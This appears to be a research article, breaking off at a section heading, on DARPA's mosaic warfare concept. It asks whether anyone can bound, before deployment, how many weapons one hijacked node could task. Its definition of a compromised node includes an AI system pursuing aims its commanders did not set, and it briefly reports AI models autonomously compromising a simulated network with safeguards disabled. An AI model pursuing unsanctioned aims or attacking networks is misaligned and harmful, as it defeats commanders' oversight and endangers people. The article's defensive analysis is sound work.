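# Mosaic warfare, kill webs and the limits of estimating in advance what one compromised node could command

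## Kill webs, blast radius and the question of a prior bound

Mosaic warfare is a concept for fighting with many small, cheap units that commanders combine and recombine during an operation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, introduced it in 2017. A drone, an officer and a missile launcher with no earlier connection might strike a target together at noon and move to different tasks an hour later. The concept's designers want this flexibility because it makes the force hard to predict and hard to break. It also complicates the question of how many weapons an intruder who took over a single part of the force could order to fire, and whether anyone could work that out before the force deployed.

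A *node* is any person, platform (a vehicle, ship or aircraft), program or AI model that can give or receive orders in a force. *Tasking* a unit means giving it an order that it will accept as valid and carry out. A *compromised node* is one that an intruder controls, or an AI system that pursues aims its commanders did not set.

Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, gives an example from a ground battle. An army sends a drone or a ground robot ahead of its main force. The machine spots an enemy tank and sends back the coordinates, which other links relay to a launcher in the rear. Before the launcher fires, a person or a program has to decide on the strike. The drone, the decision-maker and the launcher are nodes, and the order to fire is the tasking. The drone only reports, so it tasks nobody. A fixed sequence of sensor, decision-maker and weapon that finds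 and strikes a target is a *kill chain*.

The US Army could not have carried out even this modest-sounding example in 2018. Tom Burns, who had just retired as head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, told Magnuson that the interfaces did not carry that kind of information and that the Army had no such vehicles to send forward.

### From the kill chain to the mosaic force

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) is a DARPA-sponsored report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute. It sorts ways of joining sensors to weapons into four stages, and the hunt for the tank differs at each one.

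At the first stage, one unit does everything. A fighter aircraft finds the tank with its own radar, its pilot decides to fire, and its own missile strikes the tank. The unit depends on nobody else, so an enemy has few communications to jam.

The next approach, the fixed system of systems, links separate platforms through information exchanges that engineers define in advance. One type of drone feeds one type of command post, which feeds one type of launcher. The launcher can then hit targets its crew cannot see, but the arrangement is rigid. Dan Patt, a co-author of the CSBA report and a former deputy to Burns, described the Cold War version to Magnuson as "very brittle" because each link between two systems took years of engineering.

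A *kill web* is a set of sensors, decision-makers and weapons that can be combined into many different kill chains. In the CSBA scheme, planners choose among those chains before the mission. A drone might work with an artillery battery on one mission and a ship on the next.

In a *mosaic force*, combinations and roles can also change during the mission. If the battery loses contact after the drone has found the tank, another launcher takes over. The drone may stop looking for targets and serve as a decoy or radio relay.

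Usage outside the CSBA report is looser. DSIAC's *DARPA’s Mosaic Warfare*, an article on a Pentagon technical information site, presents kill webs as a feature of mosaic warfare. The term has also entered official procurement. DIU's *Kill Web* describes a portfolio at the Pentagon's innovation unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces. For security, it matters when the parts of a force are joined, so "mosaic force" here always means one that recombines during the operation.

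Kill webs are attractive because they allow many more kill chains than fixed arrangements do. Suppose a force has five sensors, four decision-makers and six weapons. If each node belongs to only one fixed trio, the force has four kill chains. If any sensor can serve any decision-maker and any decision-maker can task any weapon, it has 5 × 4 × 6 = 120, and a seventh weapon would add twenty more. Patt told Magnuson that in a force with thousands of possible connections, some chain survives whatever the enemy does. But each decision-maker can also task all six weapons, instead of only one as in the fixed trios.

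### What DARPA set out to achieve

DARPA's announcement *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (4 August 2017) begins by describing how the United States was losing its military advantage. Stealth aircraft, advanced satellites and precision weapons had provided that advantage, but comparable systems were spreading around the world, and many components were on open sale. New American systems could take decades to develop, by which time commercial electronics would have overtaken them. A force built around a few highly capable aircraft also suffers badly when it loses one.

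DARPA's remedy was to get the advantage from combining cheaper and simpler systems "on demand as the conflict unfolds". Commanders could accept losing some of them, and the enemy would face more possible attacks than it could prepare for. Earlier attempts at flexible systems of systems had relied on common technical standards, which Patt thought slow to write and quick to go out of date. DARPA wanted tools that would create whatever connection a commander needed, when it was needed. Timothy Grayson, who succeeded Burns, told the Mitchell Institute, an air power research centre, that he wanted to postpone the choice of force package until as close as possible to the time of need (Breaking Defense, 2019).

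No human staff could manage so many combinations. Clark and colleagues therefore divide the work between a commander and software. The commander sets the tasks and decides which of the units in contact are available for them, and these units form the *tasking pool*. The software then works out, through a kind of bidding, which units should do what. Clark and colleagues call it the machine-enabled control system; a plainer name is *pairing software*. *Assignment rules* specify who may give whom the authority to task which units, and on what conditions. The systems this required did not exist in 2020, and the CSBA team's wargames assumed that engineers had solved the main technical problems.

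### Blast radius

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *blast radius*, a computer security term, as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. Its example is an incident in which an AI agent held a single credential that gave access to both a live database and its recovery data. Written instructions to be careful would not have changed the blast radius, because the systems checked only the credential.

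To put a figure on the idea, researchers usually draw a graph, with a point for every user, program and resource and a link for every permission. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI agents, describes methods that take the blast radius of a user or program to be the set of all resources it can reach by following the links. Some resources matter more than others, so *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service *v* a weight *w(v)* and adds the weights up:

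BR(x) = Σ w(v), over every service v that an intruder at x can reach.

The military counterpart is *command reach*, roughly the set of armed units that a node can cause to act through orders they accept. If each armed unit has a weight of one and the links are tasking relationships, the same sum is the number of units in a node's reach.

The US military already thinks about its computer networks in these terms. In its zero trust strategy, the US Department of Defense (DoD) acknowledges that intruders often get past its outer defences and then roam freely. In a zero trust design, a user or device is not trusted merely because it is inside the network, and DoD (2024) lists "Presume breach" among the tenets. DVIDS's *DISA delivers zero trust cybersecurity reference architecture* quotes an official of the Defense Information Systems Agency who gives limiting the blast radius as a purpose of such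 designs.

A compromised network is more dangerous when it controls weapons. In DefenseScoop's *The defense sector confronts the growing convergence of cyber and kinetic domains*, Charlene Laughlin of the US Space Force warns that a digital attack can have severe physical consequences without an enemy pulling a trigger. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, identifies the flexible connections among Marine Corps mosaic systems as a potential strategic vulnerability. An intrusion also does not require a large team of experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

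A military that presumes breach has good reason to want the figure before it deploys, when it can still easily decide how many launchers one program may task, which orders should need a second person's approval, and whether to field the system at all. A commander who learns the figure during a battle has worse options, such as cutting off a node that other units depend on.

It matters a great deal whether the military gets an *estimate* or a *ceiling*. An estimate is the reach a node is expected to have, and the true reach may be larger. A ceiling is a limit that reach cannot exceed as long as stated assumptions hold. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) gives an estimate. For every pair of machines in a network, it calculates the probability that an attacker who starts at one will compromise the other, then averages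 over all the pairs, counting each starting machine as compromised.

Suppose a network has ten machines, and an attacker can reach all ten from the administrator's machine but can get nowhere from any of the other nine. Of the 100 pairs of starting and target machines, counting each machine paired with itself, 19 have probability one and the rest zero, so the estimate is 19 percent. That is a fair summary of the network's exposure but no guide to the worst case, in which the attacker starts at the administrator's machine and reaches all ten.

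### The argument against a prior ceiling

For a mosaic force there is a short argument that no assessor can supply a ceiling in advance. It has four premises.

1. A node's reach depends on the tasking relationships in force. An officer who can order two launchers to fire at nine o'clock and eight at ten has four times the reach, though nobody has touched the officer's computer.

2. In a mosaic force these relationships form and change during the operation. Clark and colleagues want command relationships to follow whatever communications are available, so that commanders control the forces they can contact. When jamming breaks up the network, the pairing software regroups the force into cells under separate commanders.

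3. An assessment before deployment can examine only relationships that exist by then or that someone has planned. Clark and colleagues observe that it is hard to set requirements for such a force well in advance, because its exact make-up will vary with the capabilities at hand, the threat and the commander's tasks. They were writing about procurement, but a security assessor who asks for a list of the force's connections meets the same difficulty.

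4. A ceiling on reach requires knowing the relationships. A ceiling has to hold in every case, so a single link missing from the assessor's map could be the one that carries an order to twenty more launchers.

Therefore no assessment before deployment can bound a node's reach.

The conclusion applies only to ceilings on a node's reach that are low enough to be useful. The number of armed units in the whole force caps the reach of every node, but it does not help anyone choose between two designs or decide which node to guard. Assessors might still produce a decent estimate from exercises or simulations, and the conclusion does not cover what commanders could measure once the operation has begun.

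If the argument is sound, an official who approves a mosaic force does so without knowing the worst that one hijacked node could do with it. More time or money for testing would not provide that knowledge, because the relationships that matter do not exist during testing.

### Where an answer would have to come from

To check the argument against an existing figure, a short search of the open literature was made in December 2026. It found no estimate of a compromised node's reach in a force that reconfigures itself. One may exist in classified work or in sources the search did not cover.

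The nearest studies model a military force as a network and identify its most important nodes, but they measure what the force loses under attack. *Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method* (2025) models an aircraft carrier group, with its escorts and aircraft, under attack. It deletes one node at a time and records the percentage by which the group's combat capability falls. *Damage Maximization for Combat Network with Limited Costs* (2022) searches for the most damaging attack on a limited budget. It measures damage partly by how large a part of the network stays connected and partly by the links from sensor through command to weapon.

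Ranking nodes by how much their loss would hurt a force can give the opposite order from ranking them by how many weapons they can command. Suppose a fleet has one early-warning aircraft and three identical command terminals. Shooting down the aircraft blinds the fleet, while destroying one terminal does almost no harm because two remain. An intruder would choose a terminal over the aircraft, since any one terminal can task every launcher and the aircraft can task none.

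Computer security uses graphs to measure the right quantity, what a hijacked account can reach, but the resources in those graphs are files and services, and the permissions usually stay the same long enough for someone to map them. Some of this work does provide upper bounds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) considers chains of AI agents in which each agent hands work to the next, and requires that every agent pass on no more than its own permissions and its own remaining allowance for damage. It proves that, under this rule, an attacker who takes over an agent partway down the chain can do no more harm than the permissions and allowance at that position permit.

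None of these literatures covers a hijacked node in a force whose chains of command change by the hour, so the answer has to draw on all of them and on what DARPA and the CSBA team have written about how a mosaic force would form its pairings.

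## How a mosaic force is assembled during an operation

The CSBA report describes how a commander and the pairing software would assemble a mosaic force during an operation. DARPA has funded software that does parts of this job. Together, the report and the software show which relationships in such a force exist when it deploys and which form later.

### One task, from order to strike

Suppose a navy captain commands ships, drones and unmanned boats off a hostile coast. Her superiors want a coastal radar out of action by noon so that transport aircraft can pass. In the process Clark and colleagues describe, she chooses an overall approach and types a task order into the pairing software. In the wargame version, an order covered the task's nature, context, place, time and priority, and the risk the commander would accept. The captain also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness,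 but she does not have to name a unit or a weapon.

The software then finds the units that are in contact with her and could do the work, and it keeps their number small enough for one commander to manage. Suppose the area holds twenty armed units and fourteen of them are in contact. The captain marks nine of the fourteen as available, because she wants the other five to defend her ships. Those nine are the tasking pool for this order.

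Next the software queries each of the nine, and each unit's computer returns a bid listing the unit's distance from the target, relevant capabilities and physical state. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which gives a trip to the driver with a suitable car who can arrive soonest. A lightly armed drone ten minutes from the radar might therefore be chosen over a better-armed one an hour away.

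The software simulates different combinations of bidders and offers the captain one or more courses of action. Each lists the units involved, their tactics and their movements for every simultaneous task. For the radar, one drone might act as a decoy while a second jams the radar and an unmanned boat fires two missiles. Because the software checks so many combinations, some proposals will look odd to an experienced officer. Clark and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar plan may have a lower calculated chance of success, but argue that it could still work better in practice because the enemy would not expect it.

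The captain and her staff check the proposals against her strategy and her superiors' guidance. If she dislikes them all, she changes the order and runs the software again. This was the players' only option in the wargame, because Clark and colleagues did not want them to write their own plans and fall back on habitual tactics. Once she approves a course of action, her staff sends the orders, though Clark and colleagues expect the software to do this eventually.

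The units then act on their own. If jamming cuts off their communications, each one uses its sensors and a prediction of the others' movements to avoid getting in their way. A unit reports when it has finished, when it cannot finish, or when an event the captain listed in advance occurs, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force. If the enemy shoots down the decoy, the jamming drone might take its place and another aircraft might take over the jamming.

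The captain writes the task, marks the pool and approves the plan, so a person decides at three points. Clark and colleagues contrast this with a system that would choose the tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plans, which they class as general AI. Human decisions take time, and units may move away, lose contact or be destroyed while the captain is reading. Clark and colleagues also point out that the need to review plans limits how many tasks and units one commander can handle. That limit depends on how fast people can read and think, so it would restrain an honest captain but might not restrain an intruder at her terminal, who could approve plans without reading them.

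### Auctions with and without an auctioneer

In the CSBA process, one program collects the bids and works out the result, but machines can run auctions in other ways. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey of methods for dividing work among robots, describes auctions with an auctioneer and auctions in which the robots decide the winner among themselves. In most of them, each robot bases its bid on local information, which limits how good the overall result can be.

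*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) applies the version without an auctioneer to weapons. Each armed agent knows which weapons it carries, what they cost to use and how likely they are to destroy each target. The only information common to all agents is about the targets. The method then repeats an auction phase and a consensus phase. In the auction phase, each agent works out its *marginal return*, which is how much its weapon would improve the result, and bids accordingly. In the consensus phase, the agents relay bids to one another across the network and remove the conflicts.

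A simple case shows why marginal return matters. Suppose one missile has a 60 percent chance of destroying the radar. Two such missiles, fired independently, have a chance of

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 percent.

The second missile adds only 24 points, so it may be more useful against another target. It may still be worth using on the radar if the radar is important enough, and the method in *Distributed Marginal Return* can assign several weapons to one target.

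The type of auction affects what anyone can know about the force. With an auctioneer, one program has the full list of which unit is doing which task, at least for the units it can contact. In a consensus auction, the units build that list through many short exchanges, and a small change in one drone's position or remaining missiles can change the pairings. An assessor can study the bidding method before deployment but can't see the bids, which are made during the operation.

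### Command that follows communications

The captain could use only the units she was in contact with. Clark and colleagues extend this principle to the whole chain of command and call it *context-centric* command, control and communications. They contrast it with network-centric warfare, an older American concept in which the military decides who should command whom and then builds a network to support that structure. They argue that Pentagon network projects have failed partly because the Pentagon tried to impose a command structure through a network that may be impossible to build or afford.

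Context-centric command starts from the communications that are available. Software manages the network, trading bandwidth against range and delay to connect a commander with the units her tasks require. It leaves out units that are too hard to reach or that she does not need.

Contact can be indirect, because in the networks Clark and colleagues have in mind, a unit has to communicate with only one other unit, and the network relays its messages from there. A launcher three relays away can therefore be in the captain's pool. If the enemy shoots down a relay drone and no other route exists, the launcher drops out of the pool, even though it and the captain are unharmed.

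When jamming makes the software divide the force into cells, it draws each cell so that the members can stay in contact with one another. It also keeps related tasks under one commander, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other might set conflicting priorities. The cells share data whenever a link returns. Between updates, the software in each cell uses sensors and a model to predict what the other cells are doing.

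Suppose jamming cuts off five of the captain's fourteen armed units, those in the north. At eleven o'clock, a lieutenant on a patrol boat there commanded only his own boat. At five past eleven he commands all five units, and the software does the planning because he has no staff for it. The captain is left with nine. The software transferred authority by applying a general rule when the radio links changed, without any officer naming the lieutenant.

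Clark and colleagues want very junior leaders to be able to command in this way. They see spreading command posts throughout the force as an advantage because it gives the enemy a more complicated picture to interpret. For those protecting the force, it also means that many terminals are worth hijacking even though they control almost nothing at the start.

After the CSBA report, Hudson Institute's *DoD's JADC2 strategy should empower mission command* criticised Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, for keeping the network-centric approach. It cites a study for DARPA that again recommended fitting command relationships to the available communications. The article links this to *mission command*, the practice of telling field commanders what senior leaders want and delegating to them the authority to achieve it. The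 US military treats mission command as a fallback for units that have lost contact with headquarters, but the article argues that it should be the normal method. Walton's *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, also from the Hudson Institute, credits machine control with making it possible to adapt command relationships in this way. That fits the lieutenant's case, since without the software he would have no means of planning for his five units.

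### A marketplace for other people's units

The captain chose among units in her own group. DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs program (ACK) would let a commander look for help outside that group, across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and across the services. The agency's program description, *ACK*, lists three obstacles. During a fight, a mission commander can see little of what other parts of the military could offer. Each part has its own authorities and missions, so it is hard to judge whether an air force squadron should leave its work to help a navy captain. And a commander who receives many offers needs a quick way to compare them.

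DARPA modelled its approach on online retail. A commander who needs something done is a *consumer*, and a unit or organisation that can do it is a *supplier*. Consumers make requests and suppliers make offers in what DARPA calls a "Capability Marketplace". In an ordinary headquarters, a liaison officer from another military service explains what that service can provide and passes on requests. ACK gives consumers a "Virtual Liaison", a software layer that presents a small part of the marketplace as a set of services.

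Tim Grayson, the DARPA office director who wanted to delay the choice of force package, said at a conference in June 2020 that an available asset "raises its hand" in the system, according to C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020). An aircraft might show up as able to solve an army unit's problem. The offer could also be something other than a strike, such as enough bandwidth to meet an immediate need. Grayson said the system does not consider how the aircraft gets there. A separate DARPA program, ASTARTE, works out a clear path through the airspace.

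Leaving the method open is also meant to protect secret capabilities, because suppliers can offer an effect without revealing how they would produce it. If the captain asks the marketplace to silence the radar from 11:50 until noon, the supplier might use a jamming aircraft, a submarine's missile or an intrusion into the radar's computers. She would need to know only that the radar will be silent.

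This secrecy makes reach harder to measure, because a consumer could have a large reach that nobody on the consumer's side can count. If the captain does not know which units her request sets in motion, an inspector cannot find out by questioning her or examining her terminal. The inspector would see a list of effects and would need the suppliers' records to identify the armed units behind them. Those records may belong to several services, and some will be highly classified.

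ACK is a decision aid whose matching software recommends options for a commander to choose from. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* describes a first version that the defence company BAE Systems built with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software. During a live exercise, the program took in information feeds, tracked the state of planned tasks and generated options for fitting in new ones. It can add tasks against new targets to a plan with hundreds of missions in a fraction of a second per target. DARPA then gave BAE Systems $6.5 million to scale it up.

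In DARPA's description, the program was still looking for the right language for bids and offers, and still studying how many consumers, suppliers and constraints a marketplace could handle. Both questions matter for security. A language that lets suppliers attach conditions to their offers, such as "only against radars" or "only for this commander", would limit what a hijacked consumer could obtain, unlike one that lets them say only "available".

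### Data links made to order

A match is useless if the two units' computers cannot exchange messages. Military systems use many message formats, some of them decades old. If engineers write a separate translator for every pair, the work grows much faster than the force. The number of pairs among *n* systems is

n(n − 1) / 2,

which comes to 45 for ten systems, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Grayson told Breaking Defense that this is why integration programs become so slow and expensive. A single common standard needs only one translator for each system, but it has the drawbacks that Patt saw in earlier efforts.

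DARPA's alternative is a tool called STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems). Fortunato (2016), in *STITCHES*, describes how it avoids both problems. Engineers build up a *field and transform graph*. Each point is a piece of a message, such as the time or position, in the form that one system uses. Each link is a short rule for converting between two such pieces. The engineers responsible for those two systems write the rule without needing anyone else's agreement.

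To connect systems that have no direct rule, the software searches the graph for a path and applies the rules along it in turn. In Fortunato's example, a radar, a tracker and a display record time differently. The tracker's time is the radar's time minus 17, and the display's time is the radar's time minus 36. Nobody has written a rule from the tracker to the display, so the software goes through the radar:

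radar time = tracker time + 17

display time = radar time − 36 = tracker time − 19.

Chains like this reduce the number of rules people have to write from roughly the square of the number of systems to roughly the number of systems.

To combine systems in a new way, an engineer then writes a specification naming the systems and the connections among them. STITCHES finds the chains of translations, removes unnecessary steps and generates the code for each connection. Fortunato put the time needed to prepare each new version of a system at days, and the time needed to build a new combination at hours. After trials in which military operators assembled their own force packages, Grayson gave a figure of about 45 minutes. According to a presentation published by NDIA (2016), an American defence industry association, nobody has to choose a sequence of translations until specific systems need connecting.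 A drone and a launcher may therefore have no data link until shortly before they use it.

Even so, STITCHES can connect two systems only if engineers have described both in the graph and a chain of rules links them. If a rule is missing, someone has to write it. An assessor with the graph could therefore work out before deployment which connections the tool could generate. That list would be much longer than the list of connections in use, and it would stay complete only until an engineer added a rule.

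A data link also does not by itself grant the authority to give orders. A radar can send its tracks to a launcher without being able to order a launch. Fortunato leaves the choice of configuration outside the tool. Mission software or a user decides which configuration should be active and sends a message that switches the connections.

The tool protects the links it creates. It blocks interfaces that a configuration does not use, and monitoring code suppresses any message whose contents break the properties that engineers have listed. A message authentication code lets the receiver check that a message came from someone with the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. These measures help against outsiders and malformed data but offer less protection against a hijacked node, which may have the right key and can send a well-formed order.

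When engineers cannot change an older system's software, its translation code has to run on a separate computer. That computer sits between the old system and the rest of the force, so an assessor has to count it as a node even though no commander would think of it as one.

Trimble's *USAF Takes Over DARPA’s STITCHES Data Translator* reports that DARPA has since handed the tool to the US Air Force. Staffing may limit its use more than the software does. According to FedScoop, Grayson told reporters that the military had no unit structure for using STITCHES effectively and would need "geek squads" or software engineering squadrons. A force without such people would have fewer new links during an operation, making it less flexible but easier to assess. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) does report that ACK and STITCHES played a role in one live Air Force demonstration.

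### What the wargames tested

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames, set in about 2035, to see whether a mosaic force would fight better than a conventional one. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempted overthrow. In the second, a regional power was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, American forces had to degrade a network of enemy radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war in the Indian Ocean.

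Two American teams played each game with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The Traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce and planned its operations in the usual way. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. The command cell set the strategy and could assign conventional ships and aircraft, while each planning cell received a third of the small mosaic units and a simple version of the pairing software. CSBA assumed that the Pentagon had moved 10 percent of its procurement budget towards such units, and CSBA used about $100 billion of that money to build the force.

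Each turn represented two to six hours. After each turn, the referees worked out the results using a model with no element of chance, so they could later replay the turn and see how a different choice would have worked.

To measure how puzzling a force would look to the enemy, CSBA gave every force package a *complexity score*, the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains its units could form. If a package has *s* sensors, *d* decision-makers and *w* weapons, and all of them can work together, the score is

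C = ln(s × d × w).

The force in the earlier example, which can form 120 kill chains, scores ln 120, or about 4.8. The same force organized in fixed trios scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Because the scale is logarithmic, an increase of 0.7 means roughly twice as many chains. In the third game, the lower quartile of the Mosaic scores was above the upper quartile of the Traditional scores.

An assessor can learn little about command reach from a high score. A package with thirty sensors, four decision-makers and one weapon can form 120 chains, as can one with a single sensor, four decision-makers and thirty weapons, so both score 4.8. But a hijacked decision-maker can task only one weapon in the first package and thirty in the second. A designer could make a force more confusing to the enemy by adding sensors, without increasing the number of weapons any one node commands.

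The Mosaic cells also planned faster and with less variation. Clark and colleagues attribute part of this to the software, whose proposals players regarded as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment. The Traditional team had to assign its forces and work out tactics by hand. In the third game it kept up better for a while, because returning players left the details to subordinate crews. As its losses grew, it had to plan more carefully, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

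The Mosaic team lost more units than the Traditional team in the third game, but most were small or unmanned, and the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases, while the Traditional team was still attacking long-range launchers in the last phase.

These results are weaker evidence than they look because the enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust, rather than being played by a live team. The games could show that Mosaic packages had more possible kill chains, but they could not test the theory's prediction that this would slow or confuse an opposing commander. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a live opponent in future games.

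The software was also a stand-in, without the modelling and simulation that a real system would use to test its proposals, and it worked from very simplified descriptions of the units. Clark and colleagues caution that this simplification contributed to players readily accepting most of its proposals. The games also assumed that technical problems in logistics, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles had been solved. Jamming still affected communications, but the games assumed that translation tools such as STITCHES had already solved the problem of incompatible systems.

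The Mosaic team also had more people in total, which may have helped it plan more actions at once, but the smaller Traditional team may have gained from having fewer people to coordinate. A larger problem is that only the Mosaic team had planning software. Clark and colleagues concede that a simulation tool might have sped up the Traditional team as well. The games therefore cannot separate the benefit of having many small units from the benefit of software that assigns them.

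CSBA used the games to test five hypotheses, about whether players would trust the software and whether a mosaic force would be more complex, do more at once, decide faster and carry out its strategy better. None concerned a hijacked node. As a rough estimate from the games' layout, an intruder who controlled one planning cell's terminal could have drawn on a third of the mosaic units, as well as any conventional ships and aircraft that the command cell had assigned to that cell.

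### What is fixed before deployment and what is not

Planners and engineers can settle the following before a mosaic force deploys:

- the armed units that will take part, and the weapons each one carries;
- the assignment rules, including who may mark units as available, whose approval a plan needs and whether software may send orders itself;
- the method by which the software, or the units themselves, turn bids into pairings;
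- the suppliers that may make offers in a marketplace, and the conditions they can attach;
- the systems and conversion rules in the translation graph, unless engineers add to it later.

Other facts about the force take shape only during the operation:

- which units are in contact with which commander;
- who commands each cell, including people who commanded nothing at the start;
- which units each commander puts into the tasking pool;
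- which units win the bidding, and what role each one plays;
- which supplier answers a request, possibly without the consumer learning its identity;
- which data links exist at a given moment.

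## How fluid tasking is in practice

So far the mosaic force exists in a concept, some research software and a set of wargames. Premise 2 of the argument against a ceiling is that tasking relationships form and change during the operation, but forces in the field mostly do not work that way yet. In the American exercises with the fullest public accounts, new software changed how fast target data reached a gun and how many people handled it on the way, but largely the same officers could order the gun to fire. The clearest exceptions are an Air Force demonstration in 2020 and a National Guard rocket battalion in 2026, and in both cases planners seem to have arranged the unusual tasking relationship beforehand.

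A data link does not by itself give anyone authority over a weapon, so the important question in each case is whether the weapon's crew began to accept orders from someone new or only received the usual orders by a faster route.

### Airmen, a howitzer and a mock cruise missile

From 31 August to 4 September 2020, the US Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Space Daily's *Air Force destroys surrogate cruise missile in hypervelocity projectile test* reports that the test involved 35 military platforms at 30 locations, four test ranges, 65 government teams and 70 industry teams. Over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, six target drones simulated cruise missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the weapons deployed against them included an F-16 fighter, an MQ-9 drone, a ground launcher,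 an Army howitzer and a Navy deck gun. The Air Force wanted to know whether it could repurpose such weapons to defend bases. The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles* reports hits by the drone, the fighter and the howitzer.

In an air defence scenario, DARPA's ACK software compared thousands of options and recommended which assets the commander should use and how to arrange command and control among them, an arrangement that DARPA calls a "play". Once the commander had picked a play, ACK sent it to an incident-management application and a ground-based fire-control system. Automated messages over Link 16, a military radio data network, then scrambled fighters to intercept missiles. STITCHES, another DARPA program, connected the machines.

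The order to the howitzer is the best evidence that authority moved between services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* reports that airmen in a new Air Force specialty told the Army gun to fire, although a howitzer crew normally takes its missions from an Army artillery staff. But somebody had to bring the gun to the range and supply it with an experimental projectile, so its crew must have known that the order might come from airmen. The commander could choose a shooter late, but only from a list that planners had fixed. An assessor with the exercise plan could have counted the weapons on it to find the maximum number the commander could task.

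People supervised these widely dispersed systems from tablets in a single aircraft hangar, according to Defense One's *The Air Force’s ‘Connect Everything’ Project Just Had a Big Success* (2020). If the tablets could send orders as well as display information, a hijacked one might have affected far more systems than a hijacked computer in any single battery.

### From four desks to a few clicks

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) project aims to replace the separate computer systems of intelligence, artillery and supply staffs with shared data and applications. The Army tried it in March 2025 with one battalion and its higher headquarters (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025), during the fifth "Capstone" of Project Convergence, a series of experiments with the other services and allied forces.

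Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes how a US division picked a howitzer before NGC2. A target first went to the strike cell, whose staff vetted it largely by hand and nominated it. A second cell, which managed the airspace, chose the kind of weapon. If it chose artillery, the fire control element picked the unit based on position and remaining ammunition. A fire direction cell then gave the mission to the gun. The strike cell could task no guns, the fire control element could choose among the division's artillery units, and a fire direction cell could task only its own guns.

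The Army's new artillery software, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), is meant to speed up these steps. The 4th Infantry Division used it in September 2025 at Ivy Sting 1, the first live firing with NGC2. *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*, written by Anduril, the division's lead contractor, and published in Soldier Systems Daily, reports that software from Anduril and Palantir ran the whole targeting process from headquarters to the gun. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reports that crews using AXS were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. During preparations, the older system, which dates from 1995, needed more than two hours of troubleshooting because of a problem with how it counts days.

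Both times measure how long soldiers took to get their computers working, not how long they took to fire at a target after detecting it. The exercise used one gun and one observer. Breaking Defense noted that soldiers had no range of weapons to choose from, so the firing could not show whether the software would change who tasked whom.

Ivy Sting 2, held later that autumn, used three guns and a drone. The division had spent a week training image-recognition models on the wrecked vehicles that its gunners use as targets. When a model identified a wreck as a tank, the identification generated a fire mission. In a press briefing transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, confirmed that a person still saw the target before anyone decided to fire. He had no figure when asked how much time the models saved. He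 also acknowledged that the division was working against one target and knew roughly where it was.

A program had therefore taken over part of the work of starting a fire mission, but people still decided whether to fire. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes the same division of labour across the Ivy Sting series, with models nominating targets and the commander deciding whether to order a fire mission.

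The 25th Infantry Division has been testing another version of NGC2 in Hawaii. At Lightning Surge 2, in February 2026, a forward observer sent a target from a digital device instead of reading coordinates over the radio. The target appeared on a shared map at the command post, and leaders approved it "with a few clicks", according to the Department of War's *25th Infantry Division Leads Push for Faster, Data-Driven Capabilities* (2026). A howitzer crew then received the mission.

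*Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) reports that private 5G carried missions to the guns, with satellite radios as the backup. The route could switch without changing who gave the order, because the fire direction officer still worked out whether, when and how to engage. After a later exercise in the series, Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* (2026) claimed that the technology could compress the kill chain "from minutes to seconds". Lockheed Martin, which leads that division's contractors, did not specify at which steps the timing started and stopped.

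A node's reach can grow even when the chain of command stays the same. *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the Pentagon's older way of working as a "swivel chair" model, in which analysts read data from several systems and type it into another. This is slow, but a false mission from a hijacked terminal has to get past people at several desks. If a few clicks at one command post now send a mission to a gun, an intruder there has fewer people to deceive. How much easier this makes an attack depends on which checks the Army builds into the software.

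### Borrowed rocket launchers

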